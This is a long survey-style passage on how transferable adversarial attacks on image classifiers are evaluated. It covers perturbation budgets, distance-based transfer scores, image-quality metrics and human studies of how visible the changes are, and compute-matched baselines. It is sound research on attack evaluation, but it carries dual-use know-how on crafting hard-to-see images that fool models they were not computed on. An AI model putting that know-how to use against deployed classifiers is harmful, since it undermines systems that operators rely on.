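A July 2026 study of shared vulnerabilities by Wang, Zheng and colleagues gives the most direct evidence of how much the perturbation budget affects transfer. It uses ordinary and adversarially trained (robust) versions of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and two vision transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. The main metric is the jointly correct rate on 500 competition images.

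Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that the customary perturbation of 16/255 may damage the image enough to confuse many models, even if they share no weakness. They add that researchers often attribute transfer to architectural similarity without checking whether the models differ in robustness. They therefore make untargeted transfer at 4/255 their primary test and include targeted attacks, which are unlikely to succeed through generic damage. They also test transfer between ordinary and robust versions of the same architecture.

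The table gives average rates on ordinary ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B for attacks computed on an ordinary ResNet-50. The last column shows how often the targeted attack worked on the ResNet-50 itself.

| Attack | Type | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted on surrogate, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Basic iterative attack | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 99.4% |
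| FAP | Generator | 17.1% | 5.7% | 0.1% | 73.0% |
| P2FA | Feature-level loss | 30.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 64.4% |
| MEF | Gradient stabilization | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 61.8% |
| AWT | Surrogate modification | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| BFA | Feature-level loss | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 27.0% |
| OPS | Input transformation | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 100.0% |

Reducing the budget from 16/255 to 4/255 divides PGD's rate by about 2, OPS's by 5 and BFA's by more than 7, so no single factor converts rates at one budget into rates at the other. A paper that reports 14% at 4/255 may therefore describe a stronger attack than one that reports 50% at 16/255. The ranking also changes at the smaller budget, where BFA drops from second to fourth and MEF rises from fourth to second. However, the differences among the middle attacks at 4/255 are small, and FAP leads P2FA by only three errors in 1,500 trials.

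Any attack weakens when its budget shrinks, including one that exploits a real shared weakness, so the drop at 4/255 is expected whether or not the lost successes came from generic damage. The rates at 16/255 are some evidence against the damage explanation, because PGD has the same limit as OPS but fools these victims on only 6.2% of images. PGD's smaller L2 norm may explain part of the gap between the two attacks. Testing random noise with the same L∞ and L2 norms as the OPS perturbations would show how much error generic damage causes.

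Targeted transfer is nearly zero for every attack except OPS, and at 4/255 even OPS averages only 0.3%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues consider the targeted test at 4/255 too strict for routine use. AWT and BFA usually failed on their own surrogate, which probably explains some of the low targeted rates at 16/255. The study lists ten steps for both targeted and untargeted attacks, whereas the benchmark by Wang and colleagues allows 300 for targeted ones.

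The choice of surrogate can matter as much as the attack. At 16/255, plain PGD computed on a robust Swin-B averages 78.5% on the four ordinary classifiers, more than OPS achieves from an ordinary ResNet-50. Wang, Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the usual protocol overstates transfer. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) concludes the opposite, that benchmarks understate the threat because they use only undefended surrogates. It models attack and defense as a game and finds that letting the attacker choose a defended surrogate multiplies the expected loss of accuracy by 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 on ImageNet.

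These conclusions serve different purposes. Researchers studying why models share errors need to exclude successes caused by generic image damage. For someone operating a classifier, a misclassification is the same problem whether or not generic damage caused it, provided the altered image would pass any human or automated checks.

### Transfer within families of defenses

Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that defenses of the same type tend to share weaknesses, so an attacker who beats a public example may also beat private systems built on the same idea. They did not test transfer from one type of defense to another.

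Across the four robust classifiers, PGD averages 5.8% and OPS 5.9% at 4/255. The researchers reason that if a basic attack transfers as well as a specialized one, the models must have something in common. But at 16/255, PGD averages 37.2% and OPS 48.5%, so the two attacks perform about equally only at the smaller budget.

The evidence for a shared weakness also depends on how transfer is scored. PGD examples crafted on the robust ResNet-50 fool the ordinary ResNet-50 on 5.6% of images. The study treats this as weak transfer, but the average within the robust family is almost the same, at 5.8%. The difference appears only after dividing each transfer rate by the victim's white-box rate. This raises the family average to about 18% but leaves the ordinary ResNet-50 at 5.6%, because its white-box rate is 100%.

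Wang, Zheng and colleagues provide a second kind of evidence, which does not depend on attack success. For each model, they marked each colour value in an image by whether increasing it would noticeably raise the loss, lower it, or do neither, then compared these maps between models. The maps were similar for pairs of robust classifiers and almost unrelated for other pairs.

The result is much stronger for purifiers, defenses that clean an image before it reaches an ordinary classifier. The attack used PGD on a fast diffusion-based purifier called DDIM, averaging gradients over five random runs. At 4/255, it averaged 79.5% across the eight purifiers, compared with 16.5% for PGD computed without a purifier. Including the classifier with no purifier raises the attack's average to 80.4%. The purifier tests have a clean-error floor averaging 7.3%, which is too small to explain the result.

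However, the surrogate and every victim used the same ResNet-50 behind the purifier, so the experiment covers an attacker who already has the victim's classifier. Sharing the classifier was not enough for the attack to transfer well, because it succeeded against the diffusion purifier DiffPure only 7.4% of the time when the surrogate used a simple averaging filter instead of DDIM.

The purifier results also reach a ceiling, with the published average rising from 80.4% at 4/255 to 98.8% at 8/255 and 100% at 16/255. The eight purifiers range from 58.0% to 96.2% at 4/255 but look equally weak at 16/255.

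### Measuring the distance to an error

Instead of choosing a budget, an experimenter can measure how far an image must move before the victim makes a mistake. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, build a score on this idea. They object that a high success rate may only mean that the attacker used a larger perturbation than necessary. Their method separates the direction of a perturbation, which comes from the surrogate, from its length, which they fit to the victim:

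1. Run a transfer attack on the surrogate and keep only the direction of its perturbation, u, scaled to an RMSE of one level.
2. Move the original image along that direction until the victim misclassifies it. This line search gives the distance d = min{δ : v(x + δu) ≠ y}, where v(·) is the victim's label. Because of the scaling, d is also the RMSE of the perturbation.
3. Repeat this for every image. The curve P(D) is the share of images whose distance is below D, so it gives the success rate at every distortion.
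4. Compute two reference curves for the same victim and images. The white-box curve uses the smallest distortion that any of four white-box attacks finds for each image. The query curve uses the smallest that any of three query attacks finds with 2,000 queries each, seeing only the victim's predicted label.
5. Compare the areas between the curves.

The score is

T = ∫ (P_transfer − P_query) dD / ∫ (P_white − P_query) dD

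It is 1 if the transfer attack matches the white-box reference and 0 if it matches the query reference. It is negative if the transfer attack needs more distortion than the query attacks. Since the area between two such curves equals the difference between their mean distances, the formula simplifies to

T = (mean query distance − mean transfer distance) / (mean query distance − mean white-box distance)

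Suppose there are four images with these distances, in levels:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Transfer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Query | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 10 |

The score is (10 − 6) / (10 − 0.5) = 0.42. One very hard image can change its sign. If the fourth transfer distance were 40 instead of 14, the transfer mean would be 12.5 and the score −0.26, even though the transfer attack would still beat the query attack on three of the four images and its success rate at a distortion of 6 would still be 75%.

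Distances this large do occur. Maho and colleagues show a photograph of a tram that needs a distortion of 6.94 with the best surrogate, 33.3 with a random one and 128.7 with the worst, which ruins the picture. Comparing medians or capping each distance would limit the influence of such cases.

### What the distances show

The study uses 48 ImageNet models, 47 of them from a public library and one an adversarially trained ResNet-50. It tests three transfer attacks (DI, TAIG and DWP) on 100 validation images that every model classifies correctly. For each victim, it excludes surrogates with a similar architecture, which leaves about 45 candidates.

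Detailed curves for one victim, a small transformer called CoatLite-small, show that white-box attacks fool it on half the images at a distortion of 0.19, while query attacks need 9.7. An attacker who picks a surrogate at random for a transfer attack has almost a 50% chance of doing worse than the query attacks. Across all pairs of models, negative scores are more common than positive ones. The mean score with a random surrogate is −0.16 for DI, −0.12 for TAIG and −0.72 for DWP.

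With the best single surrogate for each victim, the score stays below 0.5. Choosing the best surrogate separately for every image raises DI's score to only 0.52. Because white-box distances are so short, a score near 0.5 still corresponds to a much larger perturbation than a white-box attack needs. For CoatLite-small, the point halfway between the two reference distances is about 5 levels, or 26 times the white-box distance.

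The distances also show that no transfer attack is best for every image. DI does better than white-box attacks such as DeepFool on images that need a large distortion, but DeepFool's directions do better on images that need a small one. A comparison could therefore favour DeepFool at a small budget and DI at a large one. The budget used to compute the direction, however, made little difference, which supports treating direction and length separately.

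### Objections to the distance score

The line search requires querying the victim model, which a pure transfer attacker cannot do. Maho and colleagues acknowledge that they assume an oracle for the exact distance, and that their results therefore show the best case for transfer. They expect a real attacker to get close with a few queries. An attacker who cannot query the victim would have to guess the length, and a wrong guess would either make the attack fail or add needless distortion.

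A score of zero also understates how well transfer attacks compare with query attacks, because it ignores the number of queries. The transfer attack finds the perturbation's direction without any queries and needs only a few to set its length, whereas each reference attack uses 2,000. If the victim charges for queries or blocks suspicious users, an attacker may accept a larger perturbation to send fewer images.

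One hundred images is a small sample, especially for a mean, which a few extreme distances can shift. Joint filtering across 48 models also probably leaves images that are harder to attack than average. The score also depends on its reference attacks, so a better query attack would lower every existing transfer score. Scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same reference attacks.

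The L2 norm is a poor guide to what people notice. An RMSE of 5 can mean that every colour value changed by 5 levels, or that one in a hundred changed by 50 and the rest stayed the same.

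## How visible attacks are under the same budget

Researchers use image-quality metrics to estimate how noticeable a perturbation is, and some also ask people. Zhao and colleagues did both for 23 transfer attacks and PGD. They concluded that stealth may conflict with transferability, but their tables support this only for some attacks and metrics.

### Five metrics

| Metric | What it compares | More similar images score | Main weakness |
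|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | Mean squared change in colour values, on a logarithmic scale | Higher | Ignores where the changes are and what pattern they form |
| SSIM (structural similarity) | Brightness, contrast and structure in small windows | Higher, up to 1 | Gives little penalty to smooth changes that keep edges intact |
| ΔE (Delta E) | Perceived colour difference at each pixel, averaged over the image | Lower | Treats each pixel separately, so it misses texture |
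| LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) | A neural network's internal features for the two images | Lower | Rises after harmless shifts of the image |
| FID (Fréchet inception distance) | Feature statistics of two whole sets of images | Lower | Gives no score for a single image |

PSNR expresses the RMSE from the previous section in decibels. For 8-bit images it equals 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMSE), so the PSNR of a perturbation within 16/255 is always at least about 24.05 dB. PSNR can also be a poor measure of how visible colour changes are. *Anti-I2V*, a method for protecting photographs from misuse by video generators, changes colours in ways that, according to its 2026 paper, people notice less but PSNR and SSIM still penalize.

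LPIPS values are hard to interpret without reference points. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured an average of 0.067 for adversarial perturbations of 8/255, 0.074 for a harmless two-pixel crop and resize, and 0.006 for nearly lossless JPEG compression. The metric can also be too lenient. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that JPEG-compressed images had low LPIPS values despite significant artifacts.

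FID summarizes each set of images by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features in an Inception-v3 network, then computes

FID = ‖μ − μ′‖² + tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, warn that FID is sensitive to preprocessing and to the number of images. There is a further problem for transfer attacks: they are designed to disturb the features of image classifiers, and Inception-v3 is one. A high FID may therefore mean that the attack fooled the metric's network, whether or not a person would see anything.

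### What the metrics show at 16/255 and 8/255

The table shows some of Zhao and colleagues' results for attacks computed on ResNet-50. MI is the momentum attack, DI randomly resizes and pads the image, and GAPF and CDA are generators. The rates are error over all images. On clean images, the error is 5.3% for the vision transformer and zero for the other two victims.

| Attack | Budget | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | Vision transformer | PSNR | LPIPS | FID |
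|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 16/255 | 79.6% | 43.6% | 21.2% | 28.1 | 0.175 | 33.8 |
| MI | 16/255 | 85.7% | 55.8% | 31.4% | 24.9 | 0.290 | 47.6 |
| DI | 16/255 | 99.0% | 69.8% | 36.9% | 28.0 | 0.176 | 66.1 |
| GAPF | 16/255 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 72.5% | 25.4 | 0.250 | 215.2 |
| CDA | 16/255 | 99.2% | 97.8% | 82.1% | 24.2 | 0.337 | 1,098.6 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 53.9% | 28.0% | 12.7% | 33.7 | 0.058 | 15.2 |
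| MI | 8/255 | 67.2% | 39.4% | 17.3% | 32.1 | 0.104 | 20.2 |
| DI | 8/255 | 91.6% | 46.4% | 20.7% | 33.4 | 0.062 | 35.8 |
| GAPF | 8/255 | 93.5% | 49.2% | 22.9% | 30.8 | 0.095 | 146.5 |
| CDA | 8/255 | 45.4% | 34.4% | 15.9% | 30.5 | 0.103 | 75.6 |

At 16/255, PGD scores best on four of the five metrics. On the fifth, SSIM, both versions of RFA, which uses an adversarially trained surrogate, score higher than PGD. Zhao and colleagues suggest that RFA's perturbations are smooth and leave the image's structure mostly intact. At 8/255, one version of RFA beats PGD on FID as well as SSIM, but it fools DenseNet-121 on 22.7% of images, compared with 53.9% for PGD.

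CDA is close to the PSNR minimum, so it moves almost every colour value by nearly the full 16 levels. Its enormous FID probably arises instead because thousands of different photographs acquire similar Inception-type features, which raises FID by shifting the features' mean and shrinking their spread. These features reflect what a classifier recognises in an image, and the victim labels almost all of CDA's images "harp". Halving the budget cuts CDA's FID by a factor of more than 14, but its LPIPS by a factor of only about 3.

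### Does transferability cost stealth?

DI is the clearest counterexample. It raises PGD's rate on DenseNet-121 from 79.6% to 99.0%, yet PSNR drops by only 0.1 decibels, LPIPS rises by only 0.001, and SSIM and ΔE barely change. Only FID gets noticeably worse, nearly doubling. Since the four metrics that compare individual images hardly change, this increase is weak evidence that DI's images look worse.

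MI is much more visible than DI by PSNR and LPIPS, and it transfers less. TAP, a feature-level attack, has an LPIPS of 0.314 but does slightly worse than PGD on DenseNet-121, so a more visible attack doesn't always transfer better.

Across all 25 rows of the 16/255 results, including both versions of RFA, the rank correlation between success rate on Inception-v3 and visibility is 0.75 using FID, 0.40 using PSNR and 0.24 using LPIPS. The trade-off that Zhao and colleagues describe is therefore strong mainly for FID, the metric that is hardest to interpret as a measure of visibility.

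How stealthy DI looks also depends on the base attack it is combined with. Dai and colleagues, who follow the TransferAttack setup, report an LPIPS of 0.296 for DI, close to their 0.289 for MI and far above their 0.155 for PGD. This is probably because TransferAttack adds DI to the momentum attack, whereas Zhao and colleagues run it without momentum. If so, momentum causes most of the extra visibility and resizing adds very little.

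### Comparing attacks at equal visibility or equal success

Comparing attacks at a single budget favors weak attacks on visibility and highly visible attacks on success. The experimenter can avoid both problems by running each attack at several budgets and plotting its transfer rate against a visibility metric such as LPIPS. The curves then show which attack transfers best at a given LPIPS value and which is least visible at a given transfer rate.

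The two budgets in the table are enough for a rough version. MI at 8/255 has an LPIPS of 0.104. Drawing a straight line between the 8/255 and 16/255 results gives an estimate of how often PGD and DI would succeed on DenseNet-121 at the same LPIPS:

| Attack | Rate at 8/255 | Rate at LPIPS 0.104 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 53.9% | about 64% |
| MI | 67.2% | 67.2% |
| DI | 91.6% | about 94% |

MI's lead over PGD shrinks from 13 points to about 3, so most of its advantage at a fixed budget came from making changes that are easier to see. DI's lead stays at about 30 points or more.

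Dai and colleagues compared attacks at equal success rates, using budgets from 2/255 to 32/255 and several metrics. They argue that the conflict between transfer and stealth results from comparing attacks at a fixed budget. At 16/255, PGD's images look cleaner than those from stronger attacks, but PGD succeeds only about 32% of the time. The stronger attacks reach 32% with much smaller budgets, where they score better than PGD on the reported visibility metrics.

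The table above supports them. DI at 8/255 does better than PGD at 16/255 on DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3 and is half a point behind on the vision transformer. Its LPIPS is about a third of PGD's, but FID is again the exception, at 35.8 for DI and 33.8 for PGD. The discrepancy is larger for GAPF, which at 8/255 beats PGD at 16/255 on all three victims and on PSNR and LPIPS but has an FID more than four times as high.

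The 32% success rate in the study by Dai and colleagues is an average over seven victims and the surrogate. If PGD fools the surrogate on every image, its average on the seven victims is about 22%. The attacks compared at that level therefore mostly fail to transfer, so the curves at higher success rates are more informative. Dai and colleagues also compared attacks on a vision transformer surrogate at a success rate of about 63%. PS Attack, which was designed for stealth, had an LPIPS of 0.320, two other stealth attacks had 0.156 and 0.162, and OPS with an add-on called ST had 0.042.

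ST penalizes the largest change in the perturbation, which probably reduces the number of colour values at the limit. Adding it to MI at 16/255 lowers LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198 and raises average success from 42.9% to 44.2%. With or without ST, the perturbation generally reaches the full budget somewhere in the image, so the L∞ norm is the same. However, Dai and colleagues chose ST's strength separately for each attack, using the same 1,000 images they report results on, so the gain may be smaller on new images.

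A simpler equal-success comparison reports how much extra budget one method needs to match another. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) found that adding its method to MI at 8/255, 10/255 or 12/255 worked better than giving plain MI a budget 2/255 larger. This shows how much budget a method saves, but not how its perturbations look.

Matching an average also hides large differences between images. *RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has a mean LPIPS of 0.09 at 8/255, with a standard deviation of 0.07. An experimenter can instead adjust the budget for each image until all images have the same LPIPS, but this requires more attack runs.

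### Asking people

For their user study, Zhao and colleagues took adversarial versions of 10 original images from the 24 attacks. They paired each attack with every other attack and with itself, which gave 300 pairs per image and 3,000 in total. Ten graduate students judged which image in a pair had higher visual quality, answering "left", "right" or "similar". They rated the generators' images worst, which agrees with most of the metrics.

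This is reasonable evidence about the generators but weak evidence about attacks that look alike. If each pair received one judgment, any two attacks were compared only ten times, and a 7–3 split could easily be due to chance. More judgments per pair would still cover only ten photographs. The students also knew about adversarial examples and were comparing two altered images, so the study does not show whether someone who sees a single image would notice anything wrong.

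The task people are given can change what a percentage means. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which covers attacks on vision-language models, reports two studies with a budget of 16/255. In one, people saw a mixture of clean and attacked images and identified 42% of the attacked ones, compared with 27.4% at 8/255. In the other, people saw 40 images from four attacks and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack and about 30% of those from each of the two least visible attacks. Because all 40 images were adversarial and people had to pick half of them, the four rates had to average 50%, so they rank the attacks by visibility but don't measure how often people would detect them.

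A larger study, *Hide and Seek* (2022), collected more than 1,500 responses on 20 attacks, including backdoor attacks, which tamper with a model's training. It found that most of the attacks were not very stealthy to human eyes, and that the size, quality and content of the original image affected how stealthy they were.

### Identifying the attack from its images

Stealth can also mean that an investigator cannot tell which attack produced an image. Zhao and colleagues applied all 24 attacks to 500 photographs and trained a ResNet-18 to identify the attack, using 400 images per attack for training and 100 for testing. The network identified the correct attack 60.43% of the time, compared with 4.2% for random guessing, and the correct family 75.61% of the time, compared with about 19% for guessing. It identified the generators perfectly but often confused input transformations with other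 attacks.

A second classifier, given only the victim's five most likely labels for each image, identified the attack correctly 18.5% of the time.

These results do not measure visibility, because a network can pick up patterns that people cannot see. They also do not measure detection, because the classifier could not label an image as clean. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) makes the same distinction between identifying which attack was used and detecting that an image was attacked. An investigator would also need training images from the right attack, and accuracy could fall if the attacker used a different surrogate or budget.

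### Attacks without a norm budget

Unrestricted attacks change an image in ways that a norm measures poorly. Some recolour objects, and others alter the compressed representation from which a diffusion model or similar network rebuilds the picture. Recolouring a wall can change thousands of colour values by 50 levels and still look natural, while a much smaller change to a face may look wrong. A budget of 16/255 would rule out the changes these attacks rely on.

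Published comparisons often ignore this difference. *IDATA* (2026) compares diffusion, colour and pixel attacks at their default or recommended settings and reports success, LPIPS and FID. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) reports that its attack, computed on ResNet-50, averages 89.9% success over nine models, against 51.1% for DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model. The attack penalizes changes beyond 16/255 but does not forbid them. Because visibility was not matched, the 39-point gap could reflect a better method, larger changes to the image, or both.

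Metrics that compare an image with its original can fail completely when an attack generates a new image instead of modifying the original. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) points out that NatADiff, one of the attacks it compares, creates a new picture from the class label. LPIPS then compares two different pictures of the same kind of object, so a high value does not mean the new one looks fake.

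The best human evidence comes from *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), which showed 346 people real and attacked images and asked for ratings from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Each person rated 50 images of each kind, after tests for colour-blindness and comprehension. *SCOOTER* used an equivalence test because an ordinary significance test cannot prove that two sets of images look alike, since a small study may miss a difference. An attack passes only if there is good evidence that the mean ratings of real and attacked images are within 0.2 points of each other.

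| Attack | Type | Success on its victim | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| SemAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |

All six attacks failed by a wide margin. People rated only images that had fooled the victim, so AdvPP's relatively good score covers only the 8% of images on which it worked. NCF, the most visible attack, worked on 92%. As with PGD at a fixed budget, the attack that looks best usually fails to fool the victim.

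The victim model was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so the attacks probably had to change the images more than they would to fool an ordinary model. This may help explain why *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), which introduced cAdv, reached such a different conclusion. In its study, people saw a real and an attacked image for three seconds and chose the attacked one as more realistic 47.6% of the time (50% would mean they could not tell the two apart). People in the *SCOOTER* study averaged about seven seconds per image and did not see the original beside it.

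Automatic metrics did not reproduce the human ranking. A combined score from eight metrics put NCF first and AdvPP second to last, almost the reverse of the human order. Fazlija and colleagues also tested 15 metrics, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, on individual images. The highest rank correlation with human ratings for any attack was 0.46, and for AdvPP it was about 0.10. These results cover only unrestricted attacks, so they do not show that LPIPS is equally poor at comparing two kinds of pixel noise.

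They also counted how many of four other classifiers each image fooled, and found almost no correlation between that count and the image's rating (−0.16 to 0.08). This is limited evidence against a trade-off, because each correlation compares images from one attack at one setting and so does not show what happens when an attacker increases the strength. For SemAdv, the counts also varied little, since 92% of its images fooled none of the four.

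A matched comparison of unrestricted attacks would vary each attack's strength, have people rate the images at every setting, and compare transfer rates at the same rating. Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of one study at about £215, so testing six attacks at five settings each would cost roughly £6,450. They also tried GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in place of human raters, at about $5 per attack. It marked 95% of NCF's images as modified, but only 29% of AdvPP's.

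## Iterations, computation and fair baselines

Attacks that share a norm budget can still differ in how much computation they use. Most of it goes into evaluating gradients on the surrogate. An attack may evaluate one gradient per step, or average the gradients from several randomly altered versions of the image, called input copies. With a single surrogate, the number of gradient evaluations per image is

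G = T · N

where T is the number of steps and N is the number of copies per step. Over ten steps, a one-copy attack evaluates 10 gradients and a 20-copy attack evaluates 200. A paper can truthfully describe both as ten-iteration attacks.

| Setting | Steps | Copies per step | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customary untargeted attack, one copy | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| The same attack with 20 copies | 10 | 20 | 200 |
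| MI in the study by Zhao and colleagues | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Input transformations in the same study | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| One-copy attacks in TA-Bench | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| VT in TA-Bench | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| One-copy targeted attacks in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues | 300 | 1 | 300 |

### DI and VT with the same number of copies

Zhao and colleagues tested how much the number of copies matters by comparing DI, the resizing attack, with VT, which adds random noise. The surrogate was Inception-v3 and the victim was ResNet-50.

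| Attack | Copies per step | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| DI | 1 | 65.38% |
| VT | 20 | 68.62% |
| DI | 20 | 76.46% |

VT leads DI by 3.2 points when only VT uses 20 copies, but DI leads by 7.8 points when both do. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the reversal if the rates were computed on the study's 5,000 images. All five input transformations in the study improved with more copies. The papers that introduced SI, VT and Admix had compared these multi-copy attacks with one-copy versions of earlier attacks, which made the earlier attacks look weaker than they were.

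Zhao and colleagues attribute DI's lead to input diversity. They measured diversity as the average change that an attack's alterations cause in the logit of the model's top prediction, using 5,000 images and ten runs. The table lists their values beside the transfer rates from a ResNet-50 surrogate with five copies per step.

| Attack | Alteration | Input diversity | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | Vision transformer |
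|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | Resizing and padding | 0.23 | 99.0% | 69.8% | 36.9% |
| TI | Shifting | 0.0017 | 96.9% | 63.0% | 34.5% |
| SI | Scaling the pixel values | 0.00039 | 93.8% | 61.8% | 29.5% |
| VT | Adding noise | 0.000091 | 95.4% | 67.1% | 35.9% |
| Admix | Mixing in another image | −0.035 | 86.7% | 53.4% | 26.5% |

DI is highest and Admix lowest on both diversity and transfer, as the explanation predicts. The methods in between fit it less well. VT has a lower diversity score than SI but beats it on all three victims, and it beats TI on two. TI's diversity score is less than a hundredth of DI's, yet its transfer rate on DenseNet-121 is only about 2 points lower.

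The measure is also questionable because increases and decreases in the logit can cancel out, as Admix's negative value shows. Noise that changes the logit a lot in both directions would still score near zero. If only the size of the average change counted, Admix would rank second.

The explanation is plausible but not established, because it rests on a comparison of five attacks that differ in many ways besides diversity. A more direct test would vary DI's resizing range, which is 1 to 1.1 in this study, and check whether diversity and transfer rise and fall together.

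Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose a related explanation in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*. They argue that copies help when they produce different responses in the surrogate's early layers, because copies that look different can still give nearly the same gradient. They also tested several input transformations with 10 to 101 copies per step. More copies generally raised transfer, but some attacks kept improving while others levelled off. So even when attacks are compared using the same number of copies, their ranking may depend on that number.

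The paper that introduces FRO gives every attack 21 copies in its main comparison. FRO has the best rate in 31 of the 51 surrogate-victim pairs, so differences between transformations can remain after the number of copies is matched.

### Matched baselines for VT, IR and TAIG

Li and colleagues asked whether three attacks succeed because of their new ideas or because they compute extra gradients. For each attack, they built a simple baseline that alters the input in a similar way, averages the resulting gradients, and uses as many backpropagations per step as the attack does.

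| Attack | Its new idea | What the baseline averages over |
|---|---|---|
| VT | Correct the gradient using gradients at nearby points | Copies with random noise |
| IR | Penalize interactions between parts of the perturbation | Copies with random patches of the perturbation removed |
| TAIG | Follow integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a reference image to the attacked image | Copies with scaled pixel values and random noise |

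All three baselines lowered mean victim accuracy over ten surrogates more than the named attacks did. Li and colleagues conclude that input changes and gradient averaging may matter more than the mechanisms the original papers proposed. In this setup, those mechanisms were not necessary for the gains and, on average, brought no improvement over simple averaging with the same amount of computation.

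The theories behind the attacks could still be right. For example, removing random patches of the perturbation might also reduce the interactions that IR penalizes. To find out, researchers would have to measure those interactions in the images from both attacks.

For VT, the algebra makes the result less surprising. Let g be the gradient at the current image and ḡ the average gradient at nearby points. VT adds the correction ḡ − g to g. As Wang and colleagues write the rule, both terms refer to the same step, so

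g + (ḡ − g) = ḡ

The result is simply the average over noisy copies. If an implementation takes the correction from the previous step, the terms cancel only approximately.

Comparing attacks at equal step counts can therefore credit VT with gains that come from averaging. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, MI averages 33.1% over the 12 models other than the surrogate, and MI with VT averages 48.8%. Both run for ten steps, but VT computes many more gradients. The benchmark doesn't include MI with plain averaging over noisy copies, a baseline that would show how much of the 15.7-point gain comes from the correction.

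The benchmark does include DEM, a multi-copy relative of DI, which averages 65.5% on those 12 models, compared with 45.6% for DI. DEM also changes the resizing factors, so the extra copies may not account for the whole difference. Several later multi-copy attacks fail to beat DEM, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that some papers left out relevant baselines. They recommend that future papers report how much computation each attack uses, although their own results tables contain only success rates.

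### How transfer changes with more steps

A rate-against-iteration curve shows the transfer rate after each attack step. Zhao and colleagues found that three momentum attacks, MI, NI and PI, reach their highest transfer rate within about ten steps, and further steps can lower it. This held for four different surrogates, and when the victim was a vision transformer or PubDef, a model trained to resist transfer attacks. The other iterative families had not converged by ten steps, so the study ran them for 50.

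Any single step count therefore favours some attacks. At ten steps, momentum attacks are near their best while others are still improving. Running a hundred steps lets the slower attacks converge but may take momentum attacks past their peak.

The best number of steps also depends on the surrogate and the victim. In *LGV* (2022), the success of I-FGSM on an ordinary surrogate peaked at around 50 steps for all eight victims. On the LGV surrogate, which combines models collected during extra training, it also peaked at around 50 steps against victims from the ResNet family, but against two Inception networks it was already falling by then. *LGV* used 50 steps throughout, which favoured the ordinary surrogate over the paper's own.

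More iterations can reduce transfer even while the attack keeps succeeding on the surrogate models used to compute it. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) tracked an untargeted attack on an adversarially trained Inception-v3. Transfer peaked at about ten steps, but the loss on the surrogates kept rising. Later steps probably overfit the surrogates.

If the step size stays fixed as the number of steps T changes, researchers can compute these curves from a single run by saving the image after every step and testing all the saved images. If the step size is ε/T, each value of T needs a separate run. For example, with a budget of 16/255 and 50 steps, each step is 0.32 levels, so the first ten steps can move a colour value by at most 3.2 levels, while a ten-step attack can move it by 16.

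### Why targeted attacks need longer runs

Running too few iterations can understate an attack's success, most clearly for targeted attacks. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) noted that researchers usually stopped targeted attacks after 20 steps or fewer, following the practice for untargeted attacks. Simple targeted attacks performed poorly in those tests, and researchers turned to methods that train extra networks for each target class.

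Zhao, Liu and Larson found that a simple attack combining MI, TI and DI needed many more steps to converge. Given enough steps and a suitable loss, it outperformed the methods that required extra training. Most of the improvement came from DI, since MI or TI alone made little difference.

Their preferred loss is minus the logit of the target class, z_t. They compare it with the cross-entropy loss, where p_t is the probability the surrogate gives the target class:

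- For cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to z_t is p_t − 1.
- For the logit loss, the derivative is always −1.

As the target-class probability p_t rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target logit goes from −0.5 to −0.01. Zhao, Liu and Larson argue that this makes further progress difficult, while the logit loss keeps pushing the target logit up.

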